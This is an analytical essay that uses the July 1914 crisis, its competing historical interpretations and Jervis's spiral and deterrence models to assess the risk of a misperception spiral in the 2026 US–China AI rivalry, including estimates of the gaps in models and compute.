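# AI Rivalry and the Lessons of July 1914: Judging and Preventing Spirals of Misperception

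## The crisis of July 1914 and the AI rivalry of 2026

The July crisis was the five weeks of diplomacy, threats and military preparation that led from the murder of an Austrian archduke on 28 June 1914 to a general European war by 4 August. One well-known family of explanations attributes the war to three mechanisms: governments mistook each other's fear for aggression, felt that they had to move first, and believed that attack would beat defence. These mechanisms do not depend on the technology of 1914, so they could in principle also operate between rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), whether the United States and China or the companies that build the most capable systems. Judging whether they do requires knowing what happened in 1914, what a few terms mean, and where the AI rivals stand in December 2026.

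### From Sarajevo to Britain's entry

Europe's great powers belonged to two blocs. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, and France, Russia and Britain formed the Triple Entente. France and Russia had a firm military alliance, but Britain had promised much less. These ties could draw other powers into a local dispute. Austria-Hungary's quarrel was with Serbia, but Russia saw itself as the protector of Slav peoples such as the Serbs, Germany stood behind Austria-Hungary, and France stood behind Russia. The historian Annika Mombauer notes in *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that the alliances had arguably also helped to keep the peace for years.

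Austria-Hungary feared Serbia, which had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 and wanted the parts of the empire where other Serbs lived. German leaders feared Russia because they thought its growing army and improving railways would soon make a war against it unwinnable. Russia's leaders felt little security themselves, even though others feared their country. The British worried about a German victory, and also about a Russian victory won without their help. Ministers in every capital assumed that a great war would come sooner or later.

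On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. The head of Serbian military intelligence had helped instigate the plot, although the Serbian government had not approved it. Ministers in Vienna blamed Serbia at once, on little evidence. Several of them saw a chance to act on old grievances against Serbia, but they first needed to know what Germany would do.

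On 5 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Austria-Hungary Germany's full support, even if the matter led to war with Russia. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque". The Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin recorded the Kaiser's reasons the same day. According to Szögyény-Marich (1914), in *The “Blank Check”*, the Kaiser expected Russia to be hostile in any case, thought it "not at all ready for war", and would regret it if Austria-Hungary let so favourable a moment pass.

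Two days later the ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war with Serbia by sending demands that it would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister disagreed. They then waited more than two weeks, partly because soldiers were on leave for the harvest and partly because the French president was about to visit Russia, and they did not want the two allies to be in the same room when the news broke. From there events moved quickly:

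- 23 July: Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum in Belgrade and gave Serbia forty-eight hours to answer.
- 25 July: Serbia accepted almost all the demands. The Austro-Hungarian envoy, who had orders to break off relations whatever the reply, left the city.
- 26 July: Russia put its first preparatory military measures into force.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and soon bombarded Belgrade.
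- 30 July: Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilization, which meant calling up the reserves and moving armies to the frontier across the whole empire.
- 31 July: Germany demanded that Russia stop.
- 1 August: Germany declared war on Russia.
- 3 August: Germany declared war on France, because its mobilization plan called for beating France before turning on Russia.
- 4 August: German troops invaded neutral Belgium on their way to France, and Britain declared war on Germany.

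Britain had kept its intentions vague until almost the end. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, could not get his cabinet to agree on a commitment, and he feared that a promise of support would make France and Russia readier to fight. According to 1914-1918-online, leaders in Berlin still thought British neutrality possible and even likely. They clearly misread Britain, but historians dispute how much of the rest of the crisis was misreading. Mombauer, for one, holds that Vienna and Berlin knowingly accepted the risk of a European war.

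### Five terms

In a *security dilemma*, what one side does to feel safer makes the other side less safe. Russia saw its larger army and better railways as protection, while Germany saw them as a growing threat. A security dilemma can exist even when nobody is mistaken. The railways really could carry troops towards Germany, whatever the Tsar intended.

In a *misperception spiral*, each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for hostile ones and responds to them, which confirms the other's fear. On this reading of 1914, Russian ministers began their preparations on 26 July as a precaution that still left room for peace, but German leaders took them as a threat. The German demand of 31 July then seemed to the Russians to confirm their fears.

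Preemptive and preventive war differ in timing. *Preemptive war* means attacking in the belief that the other side is about to attack. Germany's declaration of war on 1 August, with Russian reservists already on the move, comes nearest to it. *Preventive war* means attacking now in the expectation that the other side will be stronger later. Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, made that case on 7 July when he urged his colleagues to halt a process, something "we would not be able to do later". Learning that no attack is coming this week may calm a government with a preemptive motive, but it will not calm one with a preventive motive, which is worried about its rival's growth over years.

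Finally, *offence dominance* is a condition in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending. Leaders may believe this condition holds when it does not. German planners counted on defeating France within weeks by marching quickly through Belgium, but by the end of 1914 the armies in the west were dug into trenches that neither side could break through.

### The rivals in late 2026

The most capable American models come from three *frontier developers*, companies that train the strongest models of their time: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that such models run on. The best-known Chinese laboratories are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and the leading Chinese chip designer is Huawei. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American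 companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. An American official who wants to know what "China" is doing in AI therefore has many companies to watch, and the leading one may change from season to season.

Both governments also influence the competition between the companies. Washington restricts the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and its own policy may soon change. After heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats plan bills to tighten AI regulation and limit large data centres, according to Wu, in *10张图，看懂中美AI较量* ("Ten charts to understand the US–China AI contest"). Beijing has different priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are competing along different lines from the American labs, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of official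 policy. Both countries kept racing to build more powerful models through the summer while voicing concern about the dangers, as Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reported in September.

China's published AI models are a few months behind those of the United States. The usual measure is the lag between the best proprietary models, which users can reach only through the maker's service, and the best *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this lag is a fair proxy for the gap between the two countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and found the first day on which a public proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights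 came out on 4 November, and the lag grew only because it increases by a day every day until the next release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat different answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private figure deserves more weight than it usually gets, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or by accident, to public questions. But those figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at its October launch, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*,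 wrote that no open-weight model had ranked so high relative to the frontier before.

Estimates conflict even on whether the gap is still narrowing. Wu recalls that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people in the industry put China about two years behind, and that by July 2026 some analysts had cut the estimate to about four months. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. All these figures leave out the laboratories' unpublished work. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so neither government can determine the true gap from public scores.

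The distance is much larger in *compute*, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI sites in China. They identified the cooling units on its buildings from satellite photographs, worked out from these how much electricity the machines inside could draw, and then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the racks. They estimated that the campus has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

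The estimate is loose, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range would leave Horinger at about an eighth of Colossus 2. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the comparison apparently does not overlook a much bigger one. Growth will not close the gap soon either. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's data-centre directory entry, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028.

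National figures give a broader comparison than individual sites. Wu cites International Energy Agency figures, reported by the ratings firm Moody's, that put data-centre capacity of all kinds at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025. China therefore has more than half the American capacity. Its shortage is in chips, where it has far less than half the American total. Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia, and in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two shortfalls and expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute. They name American export controls as the main obstacle to its catching up.

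So the American and Chinese governments can each find grounds for alarm in the same rivalry. Washington sees a rival that has a fraction of the chips but is about three months behind in public models. Beijing sees a foreign government limiting China's supply of the one input it cannot yet make in quantity. Both governments can hold these views without being mistaken about the facts, and to that extent the conditions for a security dilemma exist, though a spiral would require more.

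### Three questions to put to the evidence

There is less evidence about the AI rivalry of 2026 than about the crisis of 1914. Historians can read the ambassador's telegram of 5 July and the record of the ministers' meeting of 7 July, but outsiders have no equivalent for White House or Politburo discussions of AI, or for most board meetings at frontier developers. They have to rely on public statements, laws, spending and the timing of decisions, so any "yes" based on this evidence is provisional.

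Any judgement about the AI rivalry also has to consider what governments believe before it considers the technology. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think a rival's AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A state that feared a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if no AI could make such a strike possible. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives, when governments have to guess at each other's capabilities and intentions.

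*Do the rivals mistake each other's defensive steps for hostile ones and respond to them?* A yes requires evidence that one side took a step mainly for its own safety, that the other side saw it as aggressive and responded, and that the first side then took the response as confirmation of its rival's hostility. Mutual suspicion is not enough, and neither is correctly judging that a rival means harm.

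*Do leaders feel that they must move first?* In AI, moving first might mean sabotaging a rival's programme. More often it would mean training or releasing a system sooner, or with fewer precautions, than the people in charge think wise. The answer is yes if a government or company made such a decision because it expected that waiting would give a rival the advantage. Talk of winning a race is weak evidence, since politicians say such things to voters and executives say them to investors. It also matters whether leaders fear a rival that is about to act or one that will be stronger in a few years, the same difference as between preemptive and preventive war.

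*Do leaders believe that attack beats defence?* Evidence that they do would be a plan, budget or doctrine that makes sense only if the side that strikes first, or reaches some capability first, can disable or dominate the other before it recovers. The extreme version is a belief in a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The commercial equivalent is a company's belief that the first to arrive takes the market for good. Such beliefs count whether or not they are correct, but what can be done about them depends on whether they are. The generals of 1914 were largely wrong about the offensive, and better information might have made them more cautious. If attack does beat defence in AI, better information will give leaders more reason to hurry.

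## Deciding what 1914 is evidence for

The three questions come from a reading of 1914 in which fear and haste led governments into a war they would rather have avoided. Many historians reject that reading, and some think one or more governments chose the war. The lesson for a later rivalry depends on who is right. If frightened governments misread each other, a rival today mostly needs reassurance. But if one government wanted something badly enough to accept a war for it, reassurance would have made things worse by convincing that government that the risk was small. People who cite 1914 in arguments about AI have usually taken a side in this dispute, sometimes without knowing it exists. In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914*, the political scientist Jack Levy (1990) asked whether the war resulted from the leaders' interests and the limits on their freedom or from their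 mismanagement of the crisis.

### A war that nobody wanted

Mulligan (2016) points out in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* that political concerns shaped the argument over the war's origins from the outset. At Versailles in 1919 the victors blamed Germany and its allies. Most Germans believed that they had fought in self-defence, and some critics abroad blamed Paris and St Petersburg. By the 1930s a more comfortable view had spread, that impersonal forces had carried everybody into war. David Lloyd George, who became Britain's prime minister during the war, gave this view a lasting phrase when he wrote that Europe "slithered over the brink".

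In 1928 the American historian Sidney Fay argued in detail that Germany did not want a war of any kind. In his account, Germany needed to keep Austria-Hungary, its only great-power ally, and tried to hold Vienna back but failed. There is some evidence for this. Early on 30 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna to accept mediation. But this was very late. For most of the month, according to Levy, German leaders doubted Vienna's resolve, pressed it to attack quickly and did their best to sabotage British and Russian mediation efforts.

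Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) brought the idea of an unwanted war to a much larger public. The book is mainly about the first month of fighting and the war plans behind it. It hardly mentions the Balkans, as Mombauer notes in *Guilt or Responsibility?*, a survey of the whole debate. Readers who start the story after the general staffs have taken over will naturally see a process that nobody could stop, and will miss the weeks in which ministers in Vienna and Berlin were deciding how much to risk.

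Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is the best-known recent book on the shared-responsibility side, though its title makes the war sound more accidental than Clark describes. He starts in 1903, when Serbian officers murdered their king and queen. One of the conspirators later helped plan the Sarajevo assassination. Clark argues that Serbia really did threaten Austria-Hungary, and that France and Russia were willing to risk war on Serbia's behalf. He refuses to look for a guilty party and calls the crisis "the fruit of a shared political culture". German readers took this as an acquittal. In a magazine poll of January 2014, only 19% of Germans thought their country bore the main responsibility, while 58% blamed every country that took part.

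Mombauer accepts that Clark found warmongers in every capital, but objects that he leaves out much of the evidence about the German ones. The historian John Röhl made the same complaint. The omission is serious for anyone using the book as a guide to policy, because finding reckless people in every capital does not show that they all had equal influence over events.

### A war that Germany chose

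The German historian Fritz Fischer broke the consensus in 1961. One of his main pieces of evidence was the September Programme, a memorandum from the chancellor's office dated 9 September 1914. It proposed that a victorious Germany take territory from France, make Belgium a dependent state, lead a customs union across central Europe, and push Russia back from the German frontier. Fischer saw continuity between these aims and German policy before the war. His critics answered that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, approved the list five weeks after the fighting began, when victory looked close. The list is therefore better evidence of what he was ready to take once at war than of why he went to war.

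Fischer and Röhl also relied on a meeting of 8 December 1912, which historians call the War Council. The Kaiser had just learned that Britain would probably not stand by while Germany defeated France, and he summoned his senior generals and admirals. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted war, the sooner the better. Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months so that the navy could get ready. That delay would have ended in June 1914, and Röhl did not think this was a coincidence. Sceptics reply that the chancellor was absent, that no sustained programme of war preparation followed, and that Admiral Müller, whose diary is a main source for the meeting, wrote that it had produced almost nothing. The meeting is good evidence that Germany's military leaders were willing to fight, but poor evidence that they planned to start a war at a set time.

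Few historians now think the war was a premeditated war of conquest. But by the 1980s most agreed that Germany bore the largest share of responsibility, followed closely by Austria-Hungary, and Mombauer still holds a version of that view. She argues that neither Vienna nor Berlin wanted mediation. On 21 July, two days before the ultimatum reached Belgrade, Austria-Hungary had already ordered warships on the Danube to prepare. Gerd Krumeich, a German historian of the same school, thinks Berlin used the crisis to test whether Russia was ready to fight. He attributes this to fear of the future and rejects the idea that German leaders sought world power.

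Krumeich's position shows that the choice between a fearful Germany and a guilty one is partly false, because a government can be afraid and still deliberately gamble with other people's lives. Jahn (2014), in *Nobody Slid into It*, separates the decisions to go to war from the world war that resulted, which the older debate ran together. In his account, politicians consciously decided on several wars between pairs of states, and these merged into a world war, even if nobody had chosen one.

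### Russia, France and the failures of statesmen

In *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011), Sean McMeekin shifted the blame to Russia. He argued that it went to war to win Constantinople and the Straits, its outlet from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean, and that the July crisis gave its ministers the opportunity. Most specialists disagree. T. G. Otte finds no evidence of aggressive Russian designs, and Mombauer thinks that McMeekin repeats Fischer's error by studying one capital closely and neglecting the rest. But by 2012 many historians accepted a milder claim, that neither Paris nor St Petersburg had ruled war out. Stefan Schmidt's study of French policy concluded that President Poincaré wanted a diplomatic victory for the Entente and was prepared to risk war for it.

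Otte's own *July Crisis* (2014) blames individuals. He argues that every power except Britain acted from a sense of weakness and with extraordinary recklessness, and he calls the result a "near-collective failure of statecraft". Gordon Martel, who published a history of the crisis in the same year, also blames individuals, but he thinks they calculated carefully from assumptions that served them badly.

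Historians in these camps have largely given up the belief that war was inevitable, or that alliances and arms races caused it by themselves. They also agree that no leader wanted a war that would last years and kill millions. They still dispute whether Russia's mobilization was a precaution or the decisive step to war, and how far faith in the offensive distorted everyone's plans.

### Ranking what each power would accept

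"Nobody wanted war" is a nearly useless statement, in Levy's view, until one says what the alternatives were. A government may sincerely dislike war and still prefer it to everything else on offer. So he lists the four outcomes that most leaders in July 1914 thought possible and works out from the documents how each government ranked them:

- a negotiated peace, in which Serbia made large but not unlimited concessions
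- a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia
- a continental war that also involved Germany, Russia and France
- a world war, in which Britain joined France and Russia

| Government | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Germany | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
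| Russia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |
| France | Negotiated peace | Local war | World war | Continental war |
| Britain | Negotiated peace | Local war | Order of world and continental war unclear | Order unclear |
| Serbia | Negotiated peace | World war | Continental war | Local war |

Every government in the table preferred a negotiated peace to a world war, and to that extent the older historians were right. But Austria-Hungary and Germany preferred even a continental war to a negotiated peace. Their favourite outcome, a quick local war, was the one Russia liked least. Goodwill would not have removed that conflict, and Serbia would not meet even Austria-Hungary's minimum demands.

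The method also shows that the disagreement about Germany is narrow, and concerns only where Germany ranked a continental war among the possible outcomes. Fischer's school holds that Germany ranked it first, Levy second, and those who believe the war was inadvertent third. All three views hold that Germany ranked a world war last.

Levy argues that Germany ended up with its worst outcome because its political leaders expected Britain to stay out, at least at first. His best evidence is that Bethmann Hollweg reversed his policy on the night of 29 July, after the German ambassador in London reported an unmistakable warning from Sir Edward Grey that Britain could not stand aside if France were involved. Bethmann Hollweg sent Vienna a run of urgent telegrams, in which he hinted that Germany might abandon its ally. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks that news of Russia's partial mobilization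 caused the change. But Bethmann Hollweg had described that mobilization as "far from meaning war", and his tone changed sharply only after he heard from London. The order of the telegrams favours Levy's explanation, though Dale Copeland regards the whole episode as a show to shift the blame.

The mistake about Britain was understandable. French and Russian officials badly wanted Britain to fight, so wishful thinking should have made them overconfident that it would, yet they were unsure. The French chief of staff did not count on British troops in his war plan. Even Grey did not know what the cabinet would do, and on 27 July five ministers threatened to resign if it decided to fight for France.

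Rankings of this kind show the order of a government's preferences but not their strength, and Levy admits that strength matters because it determines how much risk a government will run. He also gives domestic politics more weight than some historians would. Krumeich, for example, says nobody has been able to prove that any of the main leaders went to war for domestic reasons.

Zagare (2009), in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, adds the objection that Levy leaves the status quo off his list of outcomes, although any explanation of the war has to account for why the existing order broke down. Zagare also objects that Levy has no formal model to show that these preferences would lead to war.

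Zagare models the crisis as a game with two players. Austria-Hungary and Germany are the challenger, and Russia and France are the defender. The challenger either accepts the status quo or makes a demand, as Austria-Hungary did when it declared war on Serbia and shelled Belgrade. The defender can then give way, respond in kind (a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone) or escalate (a full mobilization against Germany as well). If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can stop there, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalate in turn. All-out war follows only if both sides escalate.

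In Zagare's account, the war came because Vienna and Berlin believed that Russia would ultimately stand aside. He concludes that the war was unintended but in no sense accidental. However, his model treats each pair of allies as one player, even though Berlin and Vienna were at cross purposes by 30 July, and it does not try to explain Britain's entry, which Levy thinks was crucial.

The two analyses' shared finding matters more for AI than their differences. Both place overconfidence at the centre of the crisis: German leaders underestimated either Britain's or Russia's willingness to fight, depending on the analysis. A misperception spiral requires the opposite error, exaggerated fear. Evidence that leaders misjudged the situation in 1914 is therefore not enough to show a spiral, and a remedy for such fear would have done little to correct Bethmann Hollweg's excessive optimism.

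### What each reading recommends

Each account of the war points to a different policy, and each policy does harm if the account behind it is wrong.

| Reading of 1914 | Remedy it implies | Harm if the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wanted war (Fay, Lloyd George, Tuchman) | Reassurance, and military plans that leaders can halt | An aggressive rival sees weakness |
| Every capital was ready to gamble (Clark) | Restraint by all sides at once | The most reckless government escapes special pressure |
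| Germany sought war (Fischer, Röhl) | Deterrence: strength and plain warnings | A frightened rival finds its fears confirmed |
| Berlin gave Vienna a free hand (Krumeich, Mombauer) | Control of allies: conditions on any promise of support | A loyal ally doubts the promise and acts alone |
| Russia and France chose to risk war (McMeekin, Schmidt) | Control of allies on the defending side too | The real aggressor faces a divided coalition |
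| Statesmen failed (Otte) | Crisis management: more time, direct contact, better advice | Talks give a determined attacker time to prepare |
| Aims clashed, and leaders misjudged their opponents' resolve (Levy, Zagare) | Settle the dispute early, and state one's limits before a crisis | A firm commitment emboldens one's own side |

Nobody can follow all of this advice at once. Grey was vague in July 1914 because he was trying to combine two of the remedies, deterring Germany and restraining Russia. Luigi Albertini, who wrote a vast history of the crisis, thought a plain warning to Berlin by the afternoon of 27 July would very likely have averted the war, at least for a time. Levy broadly agrees but does not think Grey could have known this. Winston Churchill, who was a minister at the time, was certain that an ultimatum to Germany would have broken up the cabinet.

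A government can use the right-hand column without settling the historical argument. Under most of the readings, it would have helped if governments had put conditions on their support for allies and said early what they would not tolerate. Unconditional promises look bad under nearly all of the readings. The closest equivalent in AI might be a government's promise to back its own frontier developers whatever they did.

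### The crises that ended without a general war

The July 1914 crisis is famous because it led to a general war. Europe had come through several crises in the previous nine years without one, with much the same alliances and many of the same fears. In 1905 Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco, and an international conference settled the dispute. In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Russia, still weak from its defeat by Japan, backed down the following spring. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and accepted territory in central Africa as compensation. During the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, ambassadors met in London and kept the great powers out of the fighting.

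McMeekin uses these cases against structural explanations. He points out that conscription and the arms race were just as advanced in 1912 as in 1914, and that France and Russia were just as free to stay out, so something else must have changed. For Levy, the change was probably that Germany's fear of Russia had become urgent, because the Russian army reforms and railways were due for completion by about 1917.

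Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, agrees about the fear but is more hopeful. He argues that three largely separate developments, in Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, coincided by chance for about two years. Had the archduke's driver kept to the planned route, that period might have passed without war, and by 1917 the German army would have had to adopt a more defensive plan. Levy replies that the German generals could foresee this too, and would have found another occasion for war before it was too late. Neither claim can be tested, but the disagreement matters to anyone who hopes that the AI rivals need only get through a few dangerous years. If Levy is right, a government that expects its advantage to end on a known date may become more dangerous as the date approaches.

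Leaders learned from each of the peaceful crises, so the crises were not independent trials. We therefore can't count them and conclude that four out of five such confrontations end well. The humiliation over Bosnia left Russian ministers convinced they could not retreat again. Grey had worked well with Germany during the Balkan Wars, and he hoped the same patience would succeed in 1914. Holger Afflerbach, a historian who thinks the war was improbable, argues that years of successful diplomacy had made the diplomats careless. In July 1914, several governments were already reasoning by analogy from crises only a few years old.

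A proper test would compare July 1914 with crises in which the parties' aims clashed as badly but better management kept the peace. Levy asks for such a comparison but does not have one. He also warns that leaders also misread each other in crises that end peacefully, so a list of errors from July 1914 cannot by itself show that they caused the war.

### Munich, Cuba and the choice of an analogy

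People usually draw the opposite lesson from the 1930s. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to satisfy him. He seized most of the rest six months later and invaded Poland in September 1939. Politicians cite 1914 when they see a rival as frightened and Munich when they see it as an aggressor, so they have settled the hard question of what the rival wants before consulting any history.

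President John F. Kennedy drew on both 1914 and the 1930s during the Cuban missile crisis. He had read *The Guns of August* before American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962. His brother Robert recalled in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, that the president did not want anyone to write a comparable book about that October. Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, wanted to bomb the sites and told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as Munich. Kennedy chose the blockade, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to think. But when he announced it on television, he cited the 1930s as proof that unchecked aggression leads to war. He ended the crisis with a threat, a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

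Historians have come to doubt Tuchman's account of 1914, but it seems to have encouraged useful caution in Kennedy. This is only one success, and luck played a part in it, but it shows that a lesson can be sound even when the history behind it is doubtful.

Kennedy's successors had worse results. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send troops to the South. Khong found that officials used analogies to work out what kind of situation they faced, what was at stake and what to do, and to judge whether a policy was likely to succeed, whether it was right and what might go wrong. The most influential analogy was the Korean War. It led officials to see the conflict in Vietnam as an invasion of one country by another, to think that American troops could stop it, and to be wary of any step that might bring in China.

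George Ball, a senior diplomat, argued that South Vietnam was nothing like South Korea and that the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. He did not persuade his colleagues. Khong argues that people pick analogies by surface resemblance, then hold on to them and discount evidence that does not fit. He answers the objection that officials choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards by arguing that they used the same comparisons in private, where they had no public to impress, and that the comparison with Korea helps explain why they chose limited force over harsher options.

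The surface resemblances between 1914 and the AI rivalry leave open which of today's powers corresponds to which power then. Commentators often compare China to Germany, as the rising challenger, and the United States to Britain. But in Levy's account, Germany in 1914 was a strong power that feared a larger neighbour, Russia, was about to overtake it. An analyst who starts from that fear and from America's lead in chips could as easily compare the United States to Germany and China to Russia. The choice of comparison affects whether analysts focus on Chinese ambition or American impatience.

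### What an analogy can carry

Scholars of AI have more experience comparing it to nuclear weapons than to 1914. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are narrow devices, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They also note that software is much harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's dangers.

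Hatz accepts these differences but argues that most of the 43 works do not depend on a close match. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe a competition more precisely. Others draw warnings from history. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would make American superiority permanent. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would look no fairer to its rivals. A third group argues that equally ambitious ideas about AI deserve serious consideration because statesmen once took such plans seriously.

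This is a fair defence of the first and third uses, which need little resemblance between the cases. The second needs more resemblance than Hatz allows. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if Moscow's motive for refusing would also lead Beijing to refuse, and 1946 provides no evidence about China. The review also covers only works that had already adopted the nuclear comparison, so it cannot show whether a different comparison would have served them better. Several of these works concede the basic weakness that history offers one case and no way to see what would have happened otherwise.

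The same limits apply to 1914. It can supply concepts and show that a mechanism is possible, but it cannot establish how likely a war over AI is or whether China's leaders are afraid, ambitious or both.

Levy's procedure is easier to apply to AI than any verdict on the Kaiser. The outcomes might be an agreed limit on the most dangerous systems, a race that one's own side leads, a race that the rival leads, and open sabotage or war. It is useful to ask which of these each government would prefer to the best agreement it could realistically get. If both prefer the agreement, mistrust is the main obstacle and reassurance can help. If either would rather race, as Vienna preferred war to anything Serbia could concede, the other side has to change the terms or make the consequences of refusing them worse.

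## Telling a fearful rival from a hostile one

To rank the outcomes a rival would accept, a government has to know what the rival wants. It can see what the rival builds, buys, demands and threatens, but has to infer the motive. This is hard because fear and ambition often lead to the same purchases. Before 1914, the British could count Germany's battleships but could not tell from the count why Germany was building them. A German government had a reason to build them if it feared that the Royal Navy would sink its fleet in harbour, and also if it meant to challenge Britain's empire.

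### Two models with opposite advice

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the problem its standard form in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his *spiral model*, one state threatens or arms because it expects firmness to make the other behave better. The other becomes frightened and more hostile. The first decides that its threat was too mild and makes a bigger one. Two states with only minor differences can come close to war this way. In his *deterrence model*, one state makes a concession because it expects to satisfy the other. The other concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, its opponent does not believe it and pushes too far.

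| | The rival is afraid and wants only security | The rival is ambitious and feels safe |
|---|---|---|
| One side stands firm | The rival feels more threatened and arms further | The rival holds back |
| One side concedes | The rival relaxes and may respond in kind | The rival sees weakness and demands more |

Stephen Van Evera observes in his MIT lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, that a spiral needs one mistake and a failure of deterrence needs two. In a spiral, a state misjudges the effect of punishing its rival. In the deterrence model, a state misjudges the effect of conceding, and its rival then wrongly assumes that later warnings are empty. Hitler's conduct after Munich fits the deterrence model well, since he doubted in 1939 that Britain and France would fight for Poland.

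An arms build-up fits both models, and so does much of what happens next. Suppose one side issues a warning and the rival responds by arming faster. Someone who believes in the spiral model will say the warning frightened the rival, while someone who believes in the deterrence model will say it was too weak. The ambiguity is worst when a country would use the same weapons to defend itself and to attack, a problem Jervis examined in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

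The deterrence model is also much narrower than the general idea that threats can prevent attacks. According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, that the two sides have few interests in common, that the adversary knows the defender only wants to keep what it has, that concessions look like weakness, and that backing down on one issue damages a state's credibility on others. The assumption that the adversary knows the defender is harmless deserves the most suspicion. Governments easily believe this about themselves, and Van Evera counts it among the errors that cause spirals. A state that makes this error sees the other side's anger as malice or bluff, because it thinks it has done nothing to provoke the other side.

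Van Evera suggests that firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is testing whether others have noticed. He considers concessions riskier when the rival is strong, when its claim is illegitimate, and when the thing conceded would help it take more later. Defensible territory is an example, and in AI so are advanced chips. But he adds that some aggressors, such as the Kaiser's Germany, sincerely see themselves as victims and forget each hostile act as soon as they have committed it. He thinks concessions may be safer with them.

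### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

Charles Glaser's main addition to Jervis is to separate two questions that the spiral and deterrence models combine. He asks whether a state is *greedy*, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and whether it is insecure. The answers give four kinds of rival. The spiral model covers insecure states that are not greedy, and the deterrence model covers greedy states that feel secure. Neither covers states that are both greedy and insecure, which Glaser considers the most important omission.

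Both standard remedies can fail with a rival of this kind, because threats add to its fear and concessions encourage its greed. The defender needs forces that can defeat an attack but give the rival as little reason as possible to fear one. Much the same policy suits a defender who cannot tell whether the rival is greedy or afraid, so a government may be able to act sensibly before it has settled the question. But this depends on having effective defensive options. If only offensive forces can protect a country, it has to choose between adding to the rival's fear and encouraging its greed.

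Glaser's distinction also changes what counts as evidence about 1914. In his view, a historian who wanted to discredit the spiral model would have to show both that German leaders wanted a war and that insecurity was not the reason. Even a documented hostile plan would not prove a greedy motive. The fearful Germany that Krumeich describes, for example, is compatible with a spiral.

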